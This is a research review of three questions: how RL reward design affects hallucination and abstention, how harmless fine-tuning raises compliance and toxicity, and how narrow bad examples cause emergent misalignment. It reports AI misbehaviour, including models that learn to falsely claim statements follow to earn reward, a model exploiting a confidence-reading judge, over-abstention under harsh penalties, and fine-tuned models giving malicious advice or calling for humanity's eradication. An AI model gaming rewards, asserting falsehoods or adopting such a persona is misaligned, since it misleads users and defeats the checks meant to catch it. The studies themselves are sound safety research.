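Suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers within a group, draws ten answers to one question: six say "I don't know", three are wrong and one is right. The average reward is 0.1, so the right answer has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.9 and each of the others has −0.1. The advantages of the four guesses add up to 0.6 and those of the six abstentions to −0.6, so the training step makes guessing more likely. If all four guesses had been wrong, every reward would have been zero and the step would have changed nothing. Binary rewards can therefore make a model abstain less often, but they don't encourage it to abstain.

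In a controlled experiment in *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) varied the reward for an honest answer while keeping the reward for a false claim fixed. A small model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. When it didn't, the model could say so and list everything that did follow, which earned a reward r if the list was right, as it was 77% of the time. Or it could falsely claim that the statement followed, which always earned 0.6. With r at 0.47, an honest attempt earned 0.36 on average, and honest verdicts fell from 99% to zero within 40 training steps. With r at 0.97, an honest attempt earned 0.75 on average, and honest verdicts stayed above 90%.

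Telling a model that wrong answers are penalized doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 then-leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that answers everything and errs 10% of the time averages −9.1 points, while one that always declines gets zero. The experiment did not include the models' earlier checkpoints, so it can't show that RL caused this behavior.

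### Questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, compared models before and after RL. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a necessary number missing.

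All four models declined to answer less often after training. On one set of word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The training problems were all answerable, so the model had learned to guess on problems where guesses were sometimes rewarded, and then did the same on unanswerable ones. The measure may overstate the harm, however, because it counted a response as a refusal only if the answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know". A model that pointed out the missing number but put something else in the box was not counted as declining.

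Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. The table shows the results for the same Qwen model.

| Test | All training problems answerable | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct on grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
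| Correct on harder problems (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| Correct on a 2023 competition (AMC) | 57% | 50% |

The 10% mixture had little effect on the smallest model, which needed 30%. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on answerable problems more. At 50%, another model's average accuracy on these problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks. The answerable tests were all mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The factual questions came from a collection called SelfAware, in which answerable and unanswerable questions use different vocabulary. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a classifier that saw only the words of the questions could separate the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.87. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other; 0.5 is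 guessing.)

The reward also teaches a model to decline only when the question is more likely to have no answer than the model's answer is to earn the reward. If the model's answer has a 30% chance of earning the reward and the question has a 5% chance of being flawed, guessing is still the better choice, even though the guess will probably fail. For this kind of reason, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* treats whether the model's answer is right and whether anyone could answer the question as separate problems. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for signs of this distinction in models' internal activity. Classifiers trained to detect unknown facts did poorly at detecting missing information in mathematics. But the gap shrank when they controlled for wording, and they consider the matter unresolved.

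### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and many developers train them with RL on mathematics and code. Early reports about their factual reliability conflicted. In 2025, OpenAI reported more hallucination in its reasoning model o3 than in the earlier o1, while DeepSeek reported that its R1 had improved on factual questions.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that the training sequence affected hallucination. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, they compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions.

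| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

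All four models trained with both SFT and RL improved on both tests. The three RL-only models all got worse on TriviaQA, and the SFT-only models got worse on average. These are finished models whose developers used different data and starting points, so the order of training may not be the only cause.

It also measures accuracy, which is a poor measure of guessing. Guessing more often can't by itself lower accuracy, so MiMo's 30-point drop on TriviaQA must have another cause. Yao and colleagues point to two behaviors in the models that got worse: repeating the same flawed reasoning in different words, and giving a final answer that did not match the reasoning.

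*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) examined some of the same models, comparing pairs such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on three benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains in accuracy, because a model that declines to answer less often can give more right answers and more wrong ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of the full SFT and RL sequence as still under debate. These studies didn't vary the reward for declining, so they provide little evidence about whether binary grading is the cause.

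### Paying for "I don't know"

Reflection AI changed that reward when it trained Beam. The company wrote short factual questions from documents in Beam's pretraining corpus and checked the answers by web search. In the supervised fine-tuning stage that first taught Beam to decline to answer, about two-thirds of the examples were abstentions and one-third were correct answers.

The examples had to match what Beam knew. Reflection AI took an earlier checkpoint, which already had some training of this kind, and sampled 16 answers to each question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. A question became an example of declining only if no sample was correct and most were abstentions. For RL, the company kept only questions on which the model's answers received different rewards, so that the model could learn from them through GRPO.

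A correct answer received a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. For a model that is 30% sure of its answer, the expected reward is now 0.3 for guessing and 0.5 for abstaining. Answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% sure. These questions made up about 3% of the RL mixture.

Before RL, reasoning for longer tended to make the model answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Of the test questions it declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort, compared with 12% after RL. Its accuracy on questions it already knew stayed about the same, so it had not simply stopped answering. Reflection AI stresses that the training reduces wrong answers but does not add knowledge or produce more right answers.

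The other 97% of the RL tasks also changed the model between the two measurements, so the calibration questions may not account for all of the improvement. The figures also describe one of two specialist models that Reflection AI later distilled into the released Beam. Beam itself scored 10.8 on an AA-Omniscience index that combines correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Among other open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 8.6, Inkling 14.2 and GLM 5.3 22.6. Those models may know more or less than Beam, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the calibration questions either.

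An earlier version of the reward had five levels. From best to worst, they were a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection AI switched to three levels and told the judge to penalise empty answers and answers that named several possibilities.

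The new judge also treats a hedged guess as an abstention, so "It may have been 1948" earns 0.5 whether or not the year is right. The company chose this partly to keep the model from refusing too often on other tasks, where a tentative answer is useful. The drawback is that a hedged falsehood earns as much as a plain "I don't know."

### When a model declines too much

A model that declines to answer every question never hallucinates, so a lower rate of false answers is not enough to show that training worked. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard mathematics problems, varying the penalty for errors between versions.

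| Penalty during training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave up one correct answer for every five errors it avoided. When the penalty was raised from 1 to 10, it gave up about seven correct answers for each further error avoided. The more cautious model is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a correct one does good. This may be true for questions about drug doses but is unlikely for homework questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

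Harsh penalties for wrong answers can make a model stop answering altogether. On logic puzzles, a model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 declined every question. Bottman and Oblomkov used a model's accuracy before RL to predict the penalty at which this would happen. Their model got 70% of grade-school mathematics problems right when it answered, so the predicted threshold was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. After training, the model still answered at a penalty of about 3 but declined nearly everything at about 9.

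At a penalty of 9, an ideal model would still answer questions it was more than 90% sure about. A real model shares parameters between questions, so training can suppress answering in general before the model learns to tell easy questions from hard ones. Once every sample in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to reverse the change. Bottman and Oblomkov note that *KARL* (2026) deals with such early over-abstention by using separate stages for exploration and for calibrating when to decline.

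### Lost knowledge or a new willingness to guess?

When a model states more falsehoods after RL, it may have lost facts or merely stopped declining to answer. Making both versions answer every question would help distinguish the two. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 50 right and 30 wrong and declines 20. After RL, it gets 54 right and 46 wrong. If the original model, when forced to answer, gets 4 of its 20 declined questions right, it also reaches 54, and the extra falsehoods come entirely from guessing. If it gets 10 right, it reaches 60, and the trained model can no longer produce some answers that the original could.

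The hallucination tax looks like a change in the models' willingness to refuse, since adding a few unanswerable problems to the training mixture made them refuse much more often. But those problems might also have taught the models a skill they lacked. The evidence is clearer for models that decline too much. With a penalty of 10, one of Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle-solving models declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. In another test, they gave a model the same puzzle again whenever it declined, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could solve many of the puzzles it had declined.

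Before RL, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a statement followed from the rules. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to claim falsely that statements followed. The probe still ranked true cases above false ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models' internal activity still distinguished the two even though their answers no longer did. Word cues are a less likely explanation here than with SelfAware, because each false case was matched with a true one that had the same facts, number of rules and length.

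Other models do seem to lose information about their own uncertainty. Yao and colleagues probed reasoning models for this information and found that it was partly lost in those trained with only RL or only SFT, while probes of models trained with both were more accurate than before. A reward for declining to answer may be harder to use in the first group, because those models have less internal evidence of when they are likely to be wrong.

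## Does harmless fine-tuning make models more toxic?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a chat model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Most research on fine-tuning and safety measures this compliance, and fewer studies have tested whether harmless fine-tuning also makes the model's language more abusive. A model can comply with a harmful request in polite language, for example by drafting a convincing fraudulent invoice, so compliance doesn't measure toxicity.

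### Answering harmful requests

The concern dates from 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary data for a single pass. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which has questions and answers about images. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that received a 5 before and after fine-tuning.

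| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable categories. Harmful answers in these categories don't require abusive language, so these results are not evidence that the models became more toxic.

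### Abusive language

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured toxicity itself, using 2,400 prompts. Of these, 2,000 came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Half of the 2,000 were chosen at random, and half had high scores for severe toxicity. The other 400 prompts concerned race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens per prompt, and a hate-speech classifier labelled each output as toxic or not.

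The researchers tested base models, the developers' instruction-tuned versions, and those same tuned versions after further fine-tuning for one pass through the Dolly dataset. They did this further fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
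| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Instruction tuning lowered the rate of toxic outputs in all four models that had a public base version. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models produced fewer toxic outputs than base models. Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised the rate in five of the six models. The rate fell slightly in the sixth, Llama-2, but the fall was compatible with no change.

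Few users would see rates this high, because so many of the prompts were hostile. On the random sample, Gemma-2B's rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7% and Gemma-2-2B's from 0.2% to 1.4%. The prompts were also unfinished, and a chat model may comment on a hostile half-sentence instead of completing it. If fine-tuning makes the model more likely to complete such text, its toxicity rate on these prompts will rise even if it is no more toxic in ordinary conversation.

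The 2024 study also covered twelve variants that other developers had fine-tuned and published. An "uncensored" Llama-2-7B, meant to refuse less, gave toxic output for 10% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the original model. A Gemma-2-2B variant with a similar purpose gave toxic output for 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for the original. Removing refusals apparently does not always make a model much more toxic, though the two developers may have used different data and methods. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B had a rate of 2.4%, about twice the original's. Hawkins and colleagues lacked full information about the variants' training data, so these results cannot establish the effect of harmless data.

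Fraser and colleagues found a clear rise in toxicity in a Mistral model's responses to requests for hate speech, and a much smaller change in a Llama model's, after both were trained on Dolly. They trained each model once and tested it five times at each stage. The Mistral model also has about seven times as many parameters as the Llama model, so the difference in results may reflect size, model family or chance.

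Their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini show most clearly that compliance and toxicity can change in opposite directions. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests, probably because OpenAI builds safeguards into its fine-tuning service. A test that counted only refusals would have shown an improvement. But when the model did answer a request for hate speech, its output could be more toxic than the original model's. One answer threatened to kill the reader for voting.

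### Newer models

The 2026 studies measure compliance with harmful requests more often than toxicity, and their results vary widely between models. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small chat models on 1,000 harmless examples, which they translated into eight other languages. The table shows the share of 440 harmful English requests that the smallest model in each family fulfilled, averaged over three training runs.

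| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The Qwen model also complied with fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, so its lower figures probably reflect general damage rather than better safety. The larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, changed less, but Gemma-3-4B fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on Portuguese data.

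The effect also appears in larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models with up to 32 billion parameters became substantially more harmful after one pass through Dolly. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) used a Japanese test of medical safety to compare two Qwen3 models with versions that another developer had tuned for medicine. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models was consistently safer than its general counterparts, while three others were less safe.

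A drop in refusals doesn't always lead to more harmful answers either. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They gave it 291 harmful requests in each of four languages. An automatic safety classifier checked whether each answer was a refusal and whether its content was unsafe or controversial.

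| Language of request | Change in refusals (points) | Change in flagged answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English | −5.3 | +0.9 |
| Korean | −10.3 | +12.7 |
| Chinese | −8.1 | +4.4 |
| Swahili | −9.3 | +0.3 |

The English and Swahili increases in flagged answers are too small to distinguish from zero. In Korean, the share of flagged answers rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The model had become less likely to refuse in all four languages, but the guard detected more harmful content in only two of them. (The guard was also less reliable in Swahili.)

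People who read the Korean answers found a smaller increase than the guard did. For one training run, the guard found an increase of 14.1 points, while three Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written each answer, found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One of the researchers also read samples and detected no increase. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, so the guard may have been reacting partly to a change in style. Both the guard and the readers were judging harmful content in general, not only abuse.

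### Forgetting, new learning or chance?

Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe the results to expect under two explanations for changes in toxicity after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, its toxicity should move back towards the base model's rate. If the model learns its behaviour from the new data, different models trained on the same data should converge on a similar rate. Chance variation would make toxicity rise or fall without a consistent direction, and the result would change with the random seed.

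Their own measurements fit the first prediction in only some cases. Fine-tuning on Dolly moved Llama-3.1 86% of the way back to its base model's toxicity rate, and Gemma-2-2B 90% of the way. For those two models, fine-tuning may simply have uncovered behaviour that instruction tuning had suppressed. But Gemma-2B ended 3.8 points above its base model's rate, too large a gap for the choice of prompts to explain. Llama-2's base model had the highest rate, and fine-tuning moved Llama-2 slightly further from it.

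Convergence fits the results somewhat better. The instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before fine-tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after. However, the four base models were already fairly close together, at 5.0% to 9.2%, so the two explanations predict similar numbers for most of the models. A single run per model on a single dataset isn't enough to decide between them.

There is more evidence about compliance with harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. This could mean that a model no longer recognises harmful requests, or that it recognises them and answers anyway. *DataShield* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable after harmless fine-tuning, while a measure of the tendency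 to comply rose. This suggests that models lose the tendency to refuse but still recognise harmful requests.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a theory of why models might return to their earlier behaviour. It describes models as elastic, meaning that further training makes them rebound towards what they learned in pretraining, because the pretraining corpus is much larger than the safety data. But the paper describes this rebound in models fine-tuned in the opposite direction to their post-training, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones, so it leaves open whether harmless data has the same effect.

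Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for a rebound after training on Dolly. They grouped the examples by how strongly each one pushed on the model's parameters. The examples with the strongest push raised the share of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 3.2% to 15.1%, while moderate ones raised it to 4.9%. The examples with the strongest push also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model, as the theory implies. Llama still ended nearer to the original chat model (a KL divergence of 0.14) than to the pretrained model (0.51), but Qwen-2.5-7B ended nearer to its pretrained version. The examples with the strongest push also tended to have much shorter answers than the chat models would normally give, so learning a new format could be part of the cause.

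Two experiments make it unlikely that an arbitrary change to the network would do the same damage. Nikkumbh and colleagues changed Tiny Aya's parameters at random by as much as fine-tuning had. The share of flagged Korean answers moved by at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.1 after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones their Llama model had written. Training on these did far less harm than training on the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than at the start. The effect therefore depends on something in the content or format of the answers that is new to the model.

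Fine-tuning on harmless data may teach a model a general habit of answering. A harmless instruction set is mostly requests followed by helpful replies, and Nikkumbh and colleagues had screened refusals out of theirs. Such a set has no examples of how to handle a harmful request, so a model could learn to answer everything. When the researchers removed all the Korean examples, the share of flagged Korean answers still rose to about 18%. The model can't have learned this behavior from Korean examples, though the experiment doesn't explain why Korean was affected more than English.

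If models were simply forgetting their safety training, we would also expect those whose internals changed most to lose the most safety. Hawkins and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning shifted the internal direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. English data shifted it most in five of the six models, but often changed compliance with harmful prompts the least. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance.

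Chance explains part of the variation in the size of the increase, but not the increase itself. All of the open models that Fraser and colleagues trained became more compliant, whatever the seed, and Tiny Aya's rate of flagged Korean answers rose to between 15.5% and 19.2% in three runs. The best-supported explanation for the rise in compliance is that fine-tuning weakens a model's habit of refusing. A better test for toxicity would be to fine-tune models with very different base rates on the same data.

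### Toxic data that makes toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, created such models for another purpose. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from zero to 25%. The base model became more toxic as that share increased, up to 20%.

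They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One, steering, shifts the model's internal activity as it generates text, moving it away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives Perspective API scores, from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
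| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT on general instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

After every treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the one trained without it. Before SFT, it was 15 points more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, and afterwards it was about 2 points less toxic. General instruction data lowered toxicity here, whereas Dolly raised it in most of the chat models, so the effect of such data seems to depend on how toxic the model is to begin with. However, these were base models with no safety training to lose, so the result shows only that new data can move different models towards a similar toxicity rate.

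Li and colleagues think that a model needs examples of abuse to form a distinct internal representation of it. A network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so a rare concept may share a direction with unrelated ones. Suppressing the rare concept then damages the others too. In a toy network, the overlap shrank as examples of the rare concept became more common in the training data. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from Olmo's internal activity somewhat more accurately when a quarter of its pretraining text came from 4chan.

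Once 4chan's share passed 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. Strong steering also made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, close to the strongly steered clean model's 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was clearly less toxic at these settings, scoring 8.2 against 19.8.

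These experiments end with detoxification and do not test what happens when a customer later fine-tunes the model on harmless data. If that fine-tuning returned the model to its base toxicity rate, adding 4chan text would have made the outcome worse, because the RealToxicityPrompts score would be 46 instead of 31.

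## How can narrow bad examples produce a harmful persona?

Harmless fine-tuning mostly makes a model refuse less often, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples can make it give harmful answers to innocent questions. Jan Betley and others discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026).

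The training examples contained none of this behaviour, so training had changed the nature of the fault, not only its frequency.

How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 20% on eight open-ended questions, but 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and others had picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% is therefore the fairer estimate, although most later studies use the eight questions.

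In a control experiment, the user asked for the insecure code for a security course. The code was nearly the same, but most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so learning to write vulnerable code was not enough to cause it in GPT-4o. Giving bad code to a user who had not asked for it seemed to matter.

### Which models show the effect?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the GPT-4o result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, both with insecure code and with wrong answers about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the insecure-code result, and found the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception.

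Results for open models vary much more. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. They then had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have over 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed.

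Bad advice affects small models more reliably. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers in three fields. The table shows what share of the models' answers to the eight standard questions was misaligned.

| Model | Medical data | Legal data | Security data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
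| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After training on good answers in the same fields, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including hallucination and abuse. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For a behaviour with rate r before training and r′ after it, they report

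$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 10% to 55%, for instance, scores 0.5.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Hallucination | Abuse | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.311 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.178 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.587 |
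| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0.162 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

In six of the eight models, training on narrow bad examples made both hallucination and abuse clearly more common on other subjects. Ministral's increase may be partly due to lost ability, since its scores on general tests fell by 6.7 points, but four of the other five models barely changed on those tests. Control runs, which used the same prompts with good answers, produced almost no increase. Each figure comes from one training run per model and dataset, so the exact ranking could change with another seed.

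The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean that the model is immune. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, and the parameters it adds reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of this model's 64 layers.

Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and size. However, the largest model they tested has 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. Both studies found that insecure code is a weak trigger in smaller models. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on it scored zero, on average, on the eight standard questions. The effect therefore occurs in several model families, but the original method does not work on most open models.

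### The persona account

The leading explanation for why training on bad code can make a model hostile is that pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, including some who would deliberately give a stranger bad code. If fine-tuning makes such a character more prominent, the model can better predict the flawed answers. But it also takes on the character's other traits, which would explain why it expresses hostile views about humanity and gives harmful advice to people who say they are bored.

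A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the network's answers are a mixture of what several characters c would write, with weights w_c that add up to one:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_c w_c\, q_c(y \mid x)$$

Let the weights come from a softmax over scores s_c. Then the effect of one training example on a character's score is

$$\frac{\partial \log q(y \mid x)}{\partial s_c} = \frac{w_c\, q_c(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} - w_c$$

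The fraction is the probability that character c wrote the answer, given the answer's content. Training therefore strengthens any character for which this probability is higher than its current weight.

Suppose a model gives a malicious character a weight of 1% and a helpful one 99%. When asked for ordinary code, the malicious character would include a given security hole 60% of the time and the helpful one 2% of the time. If the training answer has the hole, the probability that the malicious character wrote it is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.0198), or 23%. Because this is far above 1%, training on the answer increases the malicious character's weight. The same weights apply to every question, so the model also becomes more likely to answer as that character when someone says they are bored.

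Suppose the user asks for the security hole for a course on security. The helpful character would then include it as often as the malicious one, so the fraction equals 1% and the training step does not change the weights. This matches the control experiment on GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning a real network could instead teach the helpful character to write insecure code, without changing the weight given to each character. The persona account works only if the general change is easier to learn than this narrow one. Anna Soligo and others argued in 2026 that it is, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026).

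The control experiment is also weaker evidence in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational one, the reverse of what the account predicts. A more sensitive measure, the probability the model assigns to preset harmful answers relative to preset harmless ones, did show the expected difference. The first training step on the insecure version shifted these probabilities towards harm more than the first step on the educational version, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both.

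### Toxic-persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o's internal activity for such characters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and people can often tell what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

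The team trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They tested each one by adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activity. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

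The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The increase in this feature's activation alone separated every misaligned model in that comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

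Reasoning models provide a different kind of evidence. After RL that rewarded bad answers, some models' written reasoning included references to a "bad boy persona" or the names of well-known jailbreak characters.

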